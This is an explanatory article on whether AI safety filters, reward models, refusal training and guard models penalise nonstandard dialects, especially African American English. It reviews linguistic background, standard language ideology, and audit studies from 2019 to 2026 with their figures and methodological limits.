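# How AI safety filters, reward models and refusals treat nonstandard dialects

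## What do standard language ideology, dialect and safety filter mean?

A nonstandard dialect is a rule-governed variety of a language that schools, courts and publishers do not treat as the norm. African American English (AAE), Appalachian English and Cockney are examples. A safety filter is software that scores or sorts text for harm. Its output can determine whether a post stays online, whether a chatbot answers a request, or whether a web page goes into a new model's training data. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked whether such filters treat a message differently when it is written in a nonstandard dialect, and whether any difference amounts to enforcing one approved form of English.

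Most of this research concerns AAE, which some sources call African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language. Researchers usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US institutions treat as the norm. AAE is not a racial trait. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum notes in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* that many African Americans do not speak it, and that its African American speakers often switch between AAE and something close to SAE within a single conversation.

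### Why linguists call dialects rule-governed

Linguists use the word "dialect" without judgement to mean a set of features that a group of speakers shares. Everyone who speaks a language therefore speaks a dialect of it, as the textbook chapter *Things linguists know about language* explains. The most prestigious variety is a dialect too. Dialects differ from slang, which is a set of words and phrases that people use within an existing grammar. A dialect has its own grammar, and its speakers show this by consistently accepting some sentences and rejecting others.

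AAE speakers can leave out the copula, which is the verb "to be" in its linking and helping uses, so *he workin'* means "he is working". The omission follows rules, though many outsiders take it for carelessness. Pullum lists ten conditions under which the verb has to stay. For example, speakers keep it in the past tense (*I was cool*), with "I" (*I'm all right*), under negation (*I ain't no fool*), and at the end of a phrase (*Couldn't nobody say what color he is*). Russian, Hungarian and Arabic have comparable rules for omitting the same verb.

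Negative concord is what critics call the double negative. In AAE, a negative verb requires negative forms of words like "anybody" and "anything", so *He di'n't see nothin'* means that he saw nothing. Standard Italian works the same way. *Non ha telefonato nessuno*, word for word "not has telephoned no one", means that nobody telephoned. Critics also object to *I ain't never seen nothin' like it*, which has three negatives. That is inconsistent with their argument that two negatives logically make a positive, because three would then make a negative.

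Habitual *be* is the feature that causes most misunderstanding. An uninflected *be* before a verb or description marks something that recurs. Green and Roeper (2007), in *The Acquisition Path for Tense-Aspect*, contrast two AAE sentences about a mechanic. *Bruce work on old Thunderbirds* could describe someone who has the skill but has never had the chance to use it. *Bruce be working on old Thunderbirds* can only mean that he does so from time to time. The marker also has its own syntax, so a speaker continues *Netta be fishing* with *and Dee do, too*, never *and Dee be, too*.

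Speakers of standard American English generally hear *He be reading* as "He is reading", according to an article from UMass Amherst. To an AAE speaker, it means that he reads habitually, even if he isn't reading now. Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student at the university, tested the difference by showing five- and six-year-olds a picture of Cookie Monster sick in bed without cookies while Elmo stood nearby eating some. When asked "Who be eating cookies?", white children tended to point to Elmo and Black children to Cookie Monster. Green and Roeper report that the AAE-speaking children chose the habitual meaning more often than the others, but that both groups did significantly better on "Who is eating cookies?"

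Outsiders who make this mistake usually don't notice, because the sentence looks like a slightly faulty version of a familiar one. The linguist Taylor Jones notes in the blog post *African American English and Cross Dialect Comprehension* that another linguist, Arthur Spears, coined the term "camouflage construction" for AAE forms of this kind. People who label text for a harm classifier, a model that scores text as harmful or harmless, can confidently misjudge a message in the same way if they don't know the dialect. The classifier then learns from the wrong label.

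Linguists do not dispute that AAE has rules. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (January 1997) called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", after a school board in Oakland, California, had drawn national ridicule for recognising its pupils' home speech. The resolution also acknowledged that Americans benefit from acquiring Standard English, and most linguists accept both points.

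### Standard language ideology

If a dialect is as regular as the standard, irregularity can't explain its low standing. Sociolinguists most often attribute that standing to standard language ideology, the belief that one idealised, uniform variety of a language is correct and that others are defective. The British linguists James and Lesley Milroy developed the concept in *Authority in Language*, and Rosina Lippi-Green applied it to American institutions.

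*The Ideology of the Standard Language* (James Milroy, 2007) describes standardisation as making every item of a kind the same, as with plugs or weights. It hardly matters which version is chosen, and the same is true of language. English has both *you were* and *you was*, but a standard needs only one of them, and the choice is arbitrary in purely linguistic terms. If *I seen it* had become standard, *I saw it* would now be the mistake. Spelling is the clearest case, since Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both *soap* and *sope*.

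Standard language ideology arises when people forget that the choice of standard form was arbitrary. They come to treat its correctness as a fact about the language, and they blame people who use another form because everyone can supposedly learn the correct one. Open discrimination by speech then seems reasonable even to people who would reject discrimination by race or class. But people who use nonstandard forms often belong to a minority ethnic group or a lower social class, so in Milroy's account language "stands proxy" for those categories.

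In *The standard language myth*, a chapter of the 1997 book *English with an Accent*, Lippi-Green asks who speaks this standard and argues that spoken Standard US English is an abstraction, which people can describe as readily as they could draw a unicorn. Dictionary editors define it as the usage of the educated, without settling who counts as educated. The chapter also reports a study in which Dennis Preston asked 76 young white people from southern Indiana to rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington DC by the correctness of their English. Mississippi came last, and the respondents agreed about it more closely than about any other state. They were ranking places on a list, which suggests that their judgments rested largely on reputation.

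Not every preference for a standard variety is ideological. Milroy accepts that standard varieties are useful because more people can understand them than can understand a local dialect. A company that wants its chatbot's answers to be understood from Lagos to Los Angeles has an ordinary practical reason to prefer SAE.

Concern for clarity and standard language ideology lead to different objections. Someone who cares only about clarity has no reason to object to *I seen it*, which nobody misunderstands, and should welcome habitual *be*, which removes an ambiguity. Someone who holds the ideology objects to both. *Language subordination*, a chapter in the 2023 edition of Lippi-Green's book, gives the example of online commenters who attack confusions of *their* and *there*, words that listeners have no trouble telling apart in speech. The chapter also argues that "I can't understand them" is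 often a rationalisation. It cites a 2003 study in which Lindemann paired native English speakers with Korean students. When the native speaker had neutral or positive attitudes toward Korean-accented English, every exchange succeeded. When the attitudes were negative, a third of the exchanges failed, and the participants rated even the successful ones as failures. Negative attitudes and difficulty in understanding may reinforce each other, and the chapter acknowledges that communication between varieties sometimes breaks down for linguistic reasons.

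### Four points at which an AI system judges language

Developers, training examples and the people who label those examples can all bias software toward some kinds of grammar. This can happen at four points in a chat system's development and use.

Filtering can happen before training begins. Developers gather huge quantities of text from the web and use a training-data filter to discard what they regard as toxic or low quality. Some filters are lists of banned words, while others are classifiers that score each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. Writers get no notice when their pages fail, and the model learns less from writing of that kind.

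The reward model comes into play later. To build one, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, and people (or, increasingly, other models) mark the better reply in each pair. The reward model then learns to assign every reply a number, *r*, so that preferred replies get higher numbers. In the usual formulation the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

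Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Developers use these scores to train the chat model to produce more of whatever scores well. If replies in AAE score slightly lower than the same replies in SAE, training makes the chat model less likely to use AAE, even though nobody wrote a rule against it.

Refusal training teaches the chat model which requests to turn down. Developers show it dangerous requests paired with the refusals they want, and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The resulting boundary is inside the model and auditors have no separate score to inspect, so researchers have to send requests and count refusals. Some refusals are outright ("hard") and others are evasive ("soft"), so counting only the hard ones misses part of the effect.

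Many companies add a guard model, which is a harm classifier built on a language model, to their deployed systems. It screens the user's prompt before the chat model answers, the reply before the user sees it, or both. Social media platforms use similar classifiers on posts. These classifiers typically give the text a score, and the system flags or blocks text that scores above a cut-off the operator chooses.

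A single user can encounter several of these at once. A message to a model trained on little AAE may pass the guard model and still be refused, and the user has no way to tell which component was responsible.

### Error rates and matched pairs

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of harmful texts that it flags. Over-flagging means that the false positive rate is higher for a dialect than for the standard variety, and under-detection means that the true positive rate is lower.

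To compare two varieties fairly, researchers need texts that differ only in variety. Random samples of AAE and SAE posts will also differ in topic, tone and the amount of real abuse they contain, and any of these could change the scores. Researchers therefore build matched pairs, in which the same message appears once in each variety. The invented counts below describe a filter that has processed 1,000 such pairs.

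| | SAE version | AAE version |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on 800 harmless messages | 40 | 80 |
| Flags on 200 harmful messages | 160 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| Flags on all 1,000 messages | 200 | 200 |

The filter is twice as likely to flag harmless AAE messages, and it misses twice as many harmful ones (80 against 40). An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would miss both differences and report equal treatment. One filter can both over-flag and under-detect, so a study that measures only one of these errors cannot rule out the other.

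The scores of the filter in the table separate harmful from harmless messages less well in AAE, and no choice of cut-off can fix that. If the filter only gave every AAE text a somewhat higher score, it would flag more of both the harmless and the harmful messages, and the operator could correct this with a higher cut-off for AAE.

Pairing also lets researchers compare results for individual messages. Suppose that, of the 800 harmless messages, the filter flags 30 in both versions, 10 only in SAE and 50 only in AAE. The 30 are mistakes unrelated to dialect. The difference between 50 and 10 is the evidence of a dialect effect. Reward models score replies rather than flag them, so researchers count how often the SAE version of a reply scores higher than the AAE version. If dialect had no effect, this would happen about half the time.

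Comparing AAE and standard English versions of a text depends on the two meaning the same thing, which is hard to ensure. In 1996 the *Washington Post* columnist William Raspberry, who is African American, wrote a comic dialogue partly in AAE. Pullum found four places where Raspberry had used habitual *be* for something happening at that moment, such as *I be sayin' hello* for "I am saying hello". A translator or language model that makes the same mistake produces two versions that differ in meaning, or an "AAE" text that no AAE speaker would write. Studies that have native speakers write or check the AAE versions therefore deserve more weight than those that rely on automatic conversion.

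### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of these systems tend to make three claims together. They are separable, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that the same meaning gets a different score, label or reply when it is expressed in a nonstandard dialect. Comparing matched pairs of texts can settle whether this happens, and the claim would be true regardless of who benefits.

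A stronger claim is that the difference disfavours dialect speakers. Over-flagging clearly does, because it removes or blocks harmless speech. Under-detection is less clear, because it lets the author of an abusive AAE message go unflagged but leaves the target unprotected, and the target may well speak AAE too. If a reward model scored AAE replies higher on some task, that would count against the claim for that task.

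The most ambitious claim is that AI systems push people toward the standard language. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) sets out a taxonomy of the ways this might happen and argues that worse service gives speakers of minoritised varieties a reason to "digitally code switch" into standard ones. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) takes the more mixed view that AI systems mostly reproduce dominant beliefs about English but sometimes offer an opening to challenge them. Error rates alone cannot decide between these positions, because they can show that speakers have a reason to change their writing but not that they do so. To show a change, researchers would have to observe users rewriting their messages, or a model's replies drifting toward SAE during training.

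## Why did toxicity classifiers read African American English as offensive?

Two research teams found that classifiers trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets flagged AAE far more often than the English of white Americans. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that AAE was flagged up to twice as often. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that it was flagged 1.4 to 2.7 times as often for most of the labels they tested. Both teams trained their own small classifiers on tweets collected in 2018 or earlier, so their results don't show how today's moderation systems behave.

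Both teams mainly compared large collections of tweets rather than matched pairs, so they first needed a way to tell which tweets were in AAE.

### Sorting tweets by dialect

Both teams used an estimator that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) from 59.2 million tweets sent in the United States in 2013. The researchers used each tweet's coordinates to find its census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user tweeted from, and treated these averages as a rough first guess about the user's language.

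The estimator refines the guess by looking at words. It keeps a separate table of word frequencies for each of the four groups and assigns every word of every tweet to one group. The probability that a word goes to group *k* is proportional to

(frequency of the word in group *k*) × (*n* + 10*c*),

where *n* is the number of other words in the tweet already assigned to group *k*, and *c* is the group's share of the user's neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood thus counts for as much as ten words of text, and the average tweet had about nine. After many passes over the data the assignments settle, and a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still come out as white-aligned if its vocabulary points that way. For a new tweet without coordinates, the estimator works from the words alone. Researchers usually count a tweet or a user as AAE-aligned at a probability of 80 percent or more.

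Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against features of AAE that linguists had already documented. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had tied to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as frequent in the Black-associated word table as elsewhere, and *sholl* for "sure" was about 1,800 times as frequent. Habitual *be* appeared 12 times as often in AAE-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones.

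The estimator therefore does find AAE, but the 2019 studies compared it with white-aligned tweets, which were also casual writing rather than Standard American English. Some 58 percent of the words most typical of white-aligned tweets were missing from a large English dictionary, compared with 79 percent for AAE-aligned tweets.

### The flagging ratios

Sap and colleagues worked mainly with two datasets. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, holds about 25,000 tweets that contained terms from an online list of hate speech. Crowdworkers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, holds about 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. A tweet's AAE probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta dataset (0.35).

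The team then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted its mistakes on tweets outside its training data. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, the Davidson-trained classifier labeled 46.3 percent of AAE tweets and 9.0 percent of white-aligned tweets offensive. The Founta-trained classifier wrongly labeled 26.0 percent of AAE tweets and 4.5 percent of white-aligned tweets "abusive".

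The Davidson-trained classifier made some errors more often on white-aligned tweets. It wrongly applied its most serious label, "hate speech", to 3.8 percent of white-aligned tweets and 0.8 percent of AAE tweets. It also classified 7.9 percent of toxic white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1 percent of toxic AAE tweets. Judged by the crowdworkers' labels, it flagged too many harmless AAE tweets but missed few toxic ones. That pattern fits a classifier that generally gives AAE tweets higher scores.

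Davidson and colleagues used simpler classifiers, which count words and short phrases, and trained one on each of five datasets. Two were the Davidson and Founta datasets. Waseem and Hovy had labelled the third for racism and sexism, feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled the fourth for Waseem, and Golbeck and colleagues had labelled the fifth for harassment. They ran each classifier on repeated samples from 1.1 million AAE-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. The last two columns below show the same comparison for only the tweets that contain the n-word in its "-a" spelling and only those that contain "bitch".

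| Training data and label | AAE-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio | Ratio, n-word tweets | Ratio, "bitch" tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
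| Founta: hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The table leaves out four labels. The Waseem and Hovy classifier applied "racism" to white-aligned tweets twice as often as to AAE-aligned ones, though it applied the label to fewer than 1 in 300 tweets in either group. The Waseem classifier showed no difference for "racism" and a small difference for the combined racism and sexism label. The Founta classifier marked AAE-aligned tweets as spam 1.9 times as often as white-aligned ones. The Waseem and Hovy row deserves little weight, because two users wrote 70 percent of the tweets labelled sexist in that dataset.

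Davidson and colleagues tested whether classifiers flagged equal shares of the two groups' tweets, which is the right standard only if both groups post abuse at the same rate. Sap and colleagues also compared false positive rates, which don't depend on that assumption. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of research on bias in language software, notes that studies of AAE use different conceptions of racial bias.

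### From a label to a blocked post

The problem starts with the annotators. Those who labelled the Founta dataset saw only the text of each tweet, not the author's profile or the conversation (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, 2021). Some AAE expressions are easy to misjudge without that context. In *I saw his ass yesterday*, the words *his ass* can simply mean "him", as Arthur Spears documented in 1998, but an annotator who doesn't know the usage sees a vulgar remark about someone. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, learned from crowdworkers' labels. In an example printed by Sap and colleagues, it gave that sentence a score of 95 percent and *I saw him yesterday* a score of 6 percent.

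A classifier turns such labels into weights. In the simplest kind, every word has a weight, and the probability that a text is offensive is

P(offensive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + …)),

where *b* is a constant and the *w*'s are the weights of the words in the text. If annotators mark most of the tweets containing a word as offensive, training gives that word a positive weight, whatever its authors meant. Suppose the rest of a message adds up to −1, which corresponds to 27 percent. One further word with a weight of 1.5 raises the probability to 62 percent. When Sap and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the Founta dataset, the words with the highest weights for "hateful" were the singular and plural of the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which many AAE speakers use among themselves without hostility. The way researchers collected the tweets, by searching for listed terms, added a second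 cause by over-representing AAE tweets that contained such words.

If dialect features add *d* to a message's toxicity score, a filter with a cut-off of *t* will also block messages that would otherwise have scored between *t* − *d* and *t*. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without any swearing. Respelling *I can't forget you* as *Cant fuhgit you* raised its Perspective score from 0.04 to 0.24. On Detoxify, a set of open-source toxicity models, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.76, and on a version designed to reduce bias it rose from 0.02 to 0.53. With a cut-off of 0.5, both Detoxify models would flag the respelled sentence, but Perspective would not.

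### Were the annotators wrong?

All of this assumes that the annotators misread AAE, but the AAE tweets in these datasets may really have been more abusive. Sap and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assumed tweets in both dialects were equally toxic on average, and that testing this would require deep knowledge of social norms. Davidson and colleagues likewise had no independent record of which tweets were abusive.

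The false positive rates partly answer this objection. Sap and colleagues counted errors against the crowdworkers' own labels, and the classifier flagged 46 percent of the AAE tweets labeled acceptable, compared with 9 percent of the white-aligned ones. Even someone who fully trusts the labels has to explain that gap, though checking the labels themselves requires a different test.

Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which three groups of crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five workers in each group rating each tweet. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw an automated estimate of its dialect, and the third also saw the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet answered with a definite "yes" 42.5 percent of the time. That figure fell to 33.1 percent among workers shown the dialect and 30.1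 percent among those shown the likely race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, showing the likely race lowered the ratings significantly, but showing the dialect did not.

The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but it is weaker evidence that the lower ratings were correct. The instructions told both informed groups that certain words, including the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, which gave the workers part of the expected answer. Some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers point out. About three quarters of the workers were white.

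A follow-up paper, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), examined whether raters' beliefs were linked to their ratings. In the first study, 641 people rated 15 posts, including five in AAE without swearing. Offensiveness ratings for these five had no significant link to any attitude in the survey, and did not differ between Black and white participants. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE that could contain swearing. Conservative and traditionalist participants rated the AAE posts as more offensive, but the effects were small (coefficients of about 0.14). These participants also rated swearing in non-AAE posts more strictly, so dislike of profanity may explain much of the result.

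The survey also measured "language purism", the belief that there is a correct way of using English, which is close to standard language ideology. Neither study found the significant link that the researchers expected between purism and rating AAE as more toxic. Purists rated vulgar posts as slightly more offensive (a correlation of 0.11), and in a pilot analysis of AAE posts, Perspective's scores tracked purists' ratings of racism more closely than other people's. These results only weakly support the idea that annotators rated AAE as more toxic because they thought it was bad English.

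Newer studies do find differences between in-group and out-group annotators, though on related but different questions. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that in-group annotators saw more of nearly every emotion in tweets than out-group annotators did. The exception was disgust, which out-group annotators saw more often in tweets with many AAE features. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), out-group annotators gave higher toxicity ratings than in-group annotators to content aimed at Black people, whatever dialect it was in.

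Part of the dispute comes from how "offensive" is defined. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* that the label in the Davidson dataset covers any text with profanity, harmful or not. An annotator who applied it to *I saw his ass yesterday* could have been following that definition. In that case, an operator who treats the label as grounds for removal is the one making the mistake.

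### Vocabulary, topic and grammar

Profanity could also explain the gap between dialects. The n-word in its "-a" spelling appeared in 2.25 percent of Davidson and colleagues' AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15 percent of their white-aligned ones. When they compared only tweets containing it, most of the ratios in the table shrank, and the hate speech ratio for the Davidson dataset reversed. The results were similar for tweets containing "bitch", except that the hate speech ratio for the Founta dataset grew from 1.8 to 2.7.

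The dialect estimator makes this problem worse because it also works from words. A slur that is common among AAE speakers raises both the estimated probability of AAE and the toxicity score, so the two will correlate even if the classifier responds to nothing else in the dialect. Sap and colleagues checked this in two ways. They recomputed the correlations leaving out each word in turn, and nearly all held. The exception was the link between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the n-word. They also replaced estimated dialect with self-reported race, using 5.4 million tweets by survey participants. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0 percent for African American authors and 13.5 percent for white authors, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 2.1 for estimated dialect. A smaller gap is expected because many African Americans tweet little or no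 AAE. So the estimator did not create the disparity, but the second check cannot separate dialect from what people choose to write about.

Topic matters. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that some topics in the Founta dataset were both disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive. Resende and colleagues tried to hold subject matter constant by comparing sentences with similar meanings and controlling for parts of speech and types of word. Texts with more AAE expressions still tended to score as more toxic, and the effect was stronger on Twitter and YouTube than in transcribed interviews.

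Harris and colleagues tried to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. They trained one classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, then ran both on 50,000 tweets with an AAE probability of at least 90 percent. Then they replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as *butt* for *ass*.

| Label | With swear words | After replacement |
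|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson-trained) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Abusive (Founta-trained) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (Founta-trained) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Replacing the words made a large difference, yet the first classifier still called nearly two thirds of the cleaned-up tweets offensive, including *Brittany dry butt*. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in the replication *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, confirmed that removing swear words lowers the flagging rate, but found that the size of the drop depended heavily on which replacements they chose, so the exact percentages mean little.

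To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues looked for four groups of AAE features, including habitual *be* and multiple negation. The Davidson-trained classifier labeled 28.5 percent of all the AAE tweets offensive, compared with between 25.4 and 28.7 percent of the tweets containing each group of features. The researchers concluded that these features had little effect.

The study's design doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every tweet in the comparison was already in AAE, so the study shows only that AAE tweets with habitual *be* fare about the same as other AAE tweets. The researchers leave comparing them with SAE versions to future work. Their list of grammatical phrases also contains slurs and swear words, which mixes the grammar and vocabulary they wanted to separate. For this generation of classifiers, there is good evidence of a penalty on AAE vocabulary and spelling,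 but the effect of AAE grammar alone remains largely unmeasured.

Classifiers penalized some kinds of vocabulary more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) revisits results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021. The four models in the HateCheck study almost never mistook ordinary swearing for hate, but they classified only 18 to 40 percent of harmless reclaimed slurs correctly. By contrast, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the Founta dataset flagged 65 percent of the tweets that contained swear words but that annotators had considered harmless. HateCheck asks only whether a text is hateful, while Zhou and colleagues also counted abusive language. Reclaimed slurs caused errors under both definitions, whereas swearing did so mostly under the broader one.

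Researchers soon tried to train classifiers not to associate African American English with offensiveness, as in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020). Results were mixed across later studies.

### An old model in 2025

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, November 2025) found that toxic-bert, a freely available toxicity model trained on comments from a public competition, still rated AAE tweets as more toxic than white-aligned ones. The test used 10,000 tweets from each group, sorted with the Blodgett estimator. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE tweets and 0.15 for white-aligned tweets. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio of almost nine, though both scores were very low. The model flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets at every cut-off between the extremes.

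These figures have the same weaknesses as the 2019 studies. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, which some surely weren't, and did not control for profanity. Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05, so a minority with high scores produced much of the difference in averages. The benchmark is still good evidence that the old pattern persists in toxic-bert.

Tests of older classifiers are poor evidence about newer systems. Ghimire tested toxic-bert but not the successor that its documentation recommends. Sabadin and colleagues write in the present tense that classifiers label AAE as offensive up to twice as often as other English, but that figure comes from the classifiers Sap and colleagues trained in 2019. Guard models built since then have learned from different text and labels, so each one has to be tested to find out how it treats AAE.

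## Do current moderation systems still over-flag dialect?

Some moderation systems still over-flag dialect, but not all do. In an audit from August 2026, an open-source filter flagged harmless prompts about twice as often in AAE as in SAE. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in either variety, but it missed slightly more harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE. Audits of other commercial services and of guard models have mostly examined slurs and identity terms, so they provide less evidence about dialect itself.

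### The same prompts in six varieties

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They took 2,216 harmful prompts from a benchmark covering 14 kinds of harm and made 2,400 harmless ones from photo captions. GPT-5.4 then rewrote these 4,616 SAE prompts in AAE, Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 matched pairs. The model refused to translate some harmful prompts, so the researchers kept only those it translated into all five dialects.

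They ran every version through three filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier from 2022. LatentGuard, from 2024, converts a prompt into a list of numbers and flags the prompt if those numbers are close enough to the numbers for any of a set of harmful concepts. OpenAI's moderation API is a free service that scores text for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share of prompts each filter flagged.

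| | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmless | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
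| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's false positive rate rose from 15.58 percent in SAE to 32.37 percent in AAE and 43.75 percent in Chicano English. A harmless prompt for a black and white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in SAE and 0.69 in AAE, and the filter flags anything above 0.5. But the false positive rate barely changed for Indian English and fell by almost half for Jamaican English.

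LatentGuard's flagging rate for harmful prompts was 15 points higher in AAE than in SAE. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging, but it counts as better detection because a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts. LatentGuard did over-flag harmless prompts in AAE, with a false positive rate about double its rate for SAE.

OpenAI's service showed no sign of over-flagging dialect, as it flagged only two to six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety. But it missed more harmful prompts in dialect, which leaves the people whom that content targets or reaches less protected. Of the 2,216 harmful prompts, it missed about 70 more in AAE than in SAE, and about 100 more in Jamaican English than in SAE. The pattern was the same in German and Arabic. The service caught 31.9 percent of harmful prompts in standard German but 24.1 percent in Bavarian, and 27.7 percent in Modern Standard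 Arabic but 25.2 percent in Egyptian Arabic.

### Dialect or unfamiliar input?

A filter that has learned mostly from SAE might stumble over any unusual text. Kim and colleagues tested this possibility with typos. For each pair, they used CLIP, a model that converts text into numbers for image generators, to measure how far the dialect version had moved from the SAE original. They then replaced, deleted and swapped random letters in the SAE prompt until CLIP put the misspelled version equally far away. If a filter reacted only to unfamiliarity, typos and dialect should have changed its flagging rate by similar amounts. The researchers call the difference the bias gap:

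bias gap = (change in flagging rate with dialect) − (change in flagging rate with typos).

All figures below are in percentage points.

| Filter and prompts | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | AAE | +16.79 | +0.03 | +16.76 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano English | +28.17 | −0.12 | +28.29 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Jamaican English | −7.54 | −0.14 | −7.40 |
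| LatentGuard, harmless | AAE | +4.29 | +3.09 | +1.20 |
| OpenAI, harmful | AAE | −3.11 | −1.16 | −1.96 |
| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican English | −4.60 | −2.79 | −1.81 |

Typos hardly affected how NSFW-T treated harmless prompts, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain its errors on AAE and Chicano English. Unfamiliarity explains much more of the change in other filters, since typos produced most of the rise that LatentGuard showed on harmless AAE prompts and about 60 percent of the drop in OpenAI's detection of harmful Jamaican prompts. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters wrongly associate the features of marginalised dialects with toxicity. Their evidence supports this for NSFW-T on those two dialects, but NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts less often in Jamaican English, which is also stigmatised.

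The typo control has two weaknesses. It matches distances measured by CLIP, but NSFW-T is built on a different language model, in which typos may shift a prompt less than they do in CLIP. GPT-5.4 also added new words when it rewrote the prompts, whereas typos only alter existing ones. The unmade bed became "all messed up", and a skateboarder in another prompt was "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". The skateboarder prompt's NSFW-T score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. A third version in casual SAE would show how much of such a rise comes from slang and informality that white speakers also use.

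No native speaker wrote or checked the prompts. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every dialect prompt back into SAE, and an automated evaluator judged that 98.5 percent of the results had the same content as the originals. This is good evidence that the meaning survived, but not that the dialect was authentic, because a translator can turn clumsy AAE into fluent SAE. Kim and colleagues accept that the check doesn't replace native speakers' judgment.

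The increase for Chicano English is the largest but the least secure, because some of it may reflect loose translation. On CLIP's scale, where 1 means identical, the harmless Chicano prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two different SAE prompts from the same category. They also did worst in the back-translation check, with 93.2 percent judged the same.

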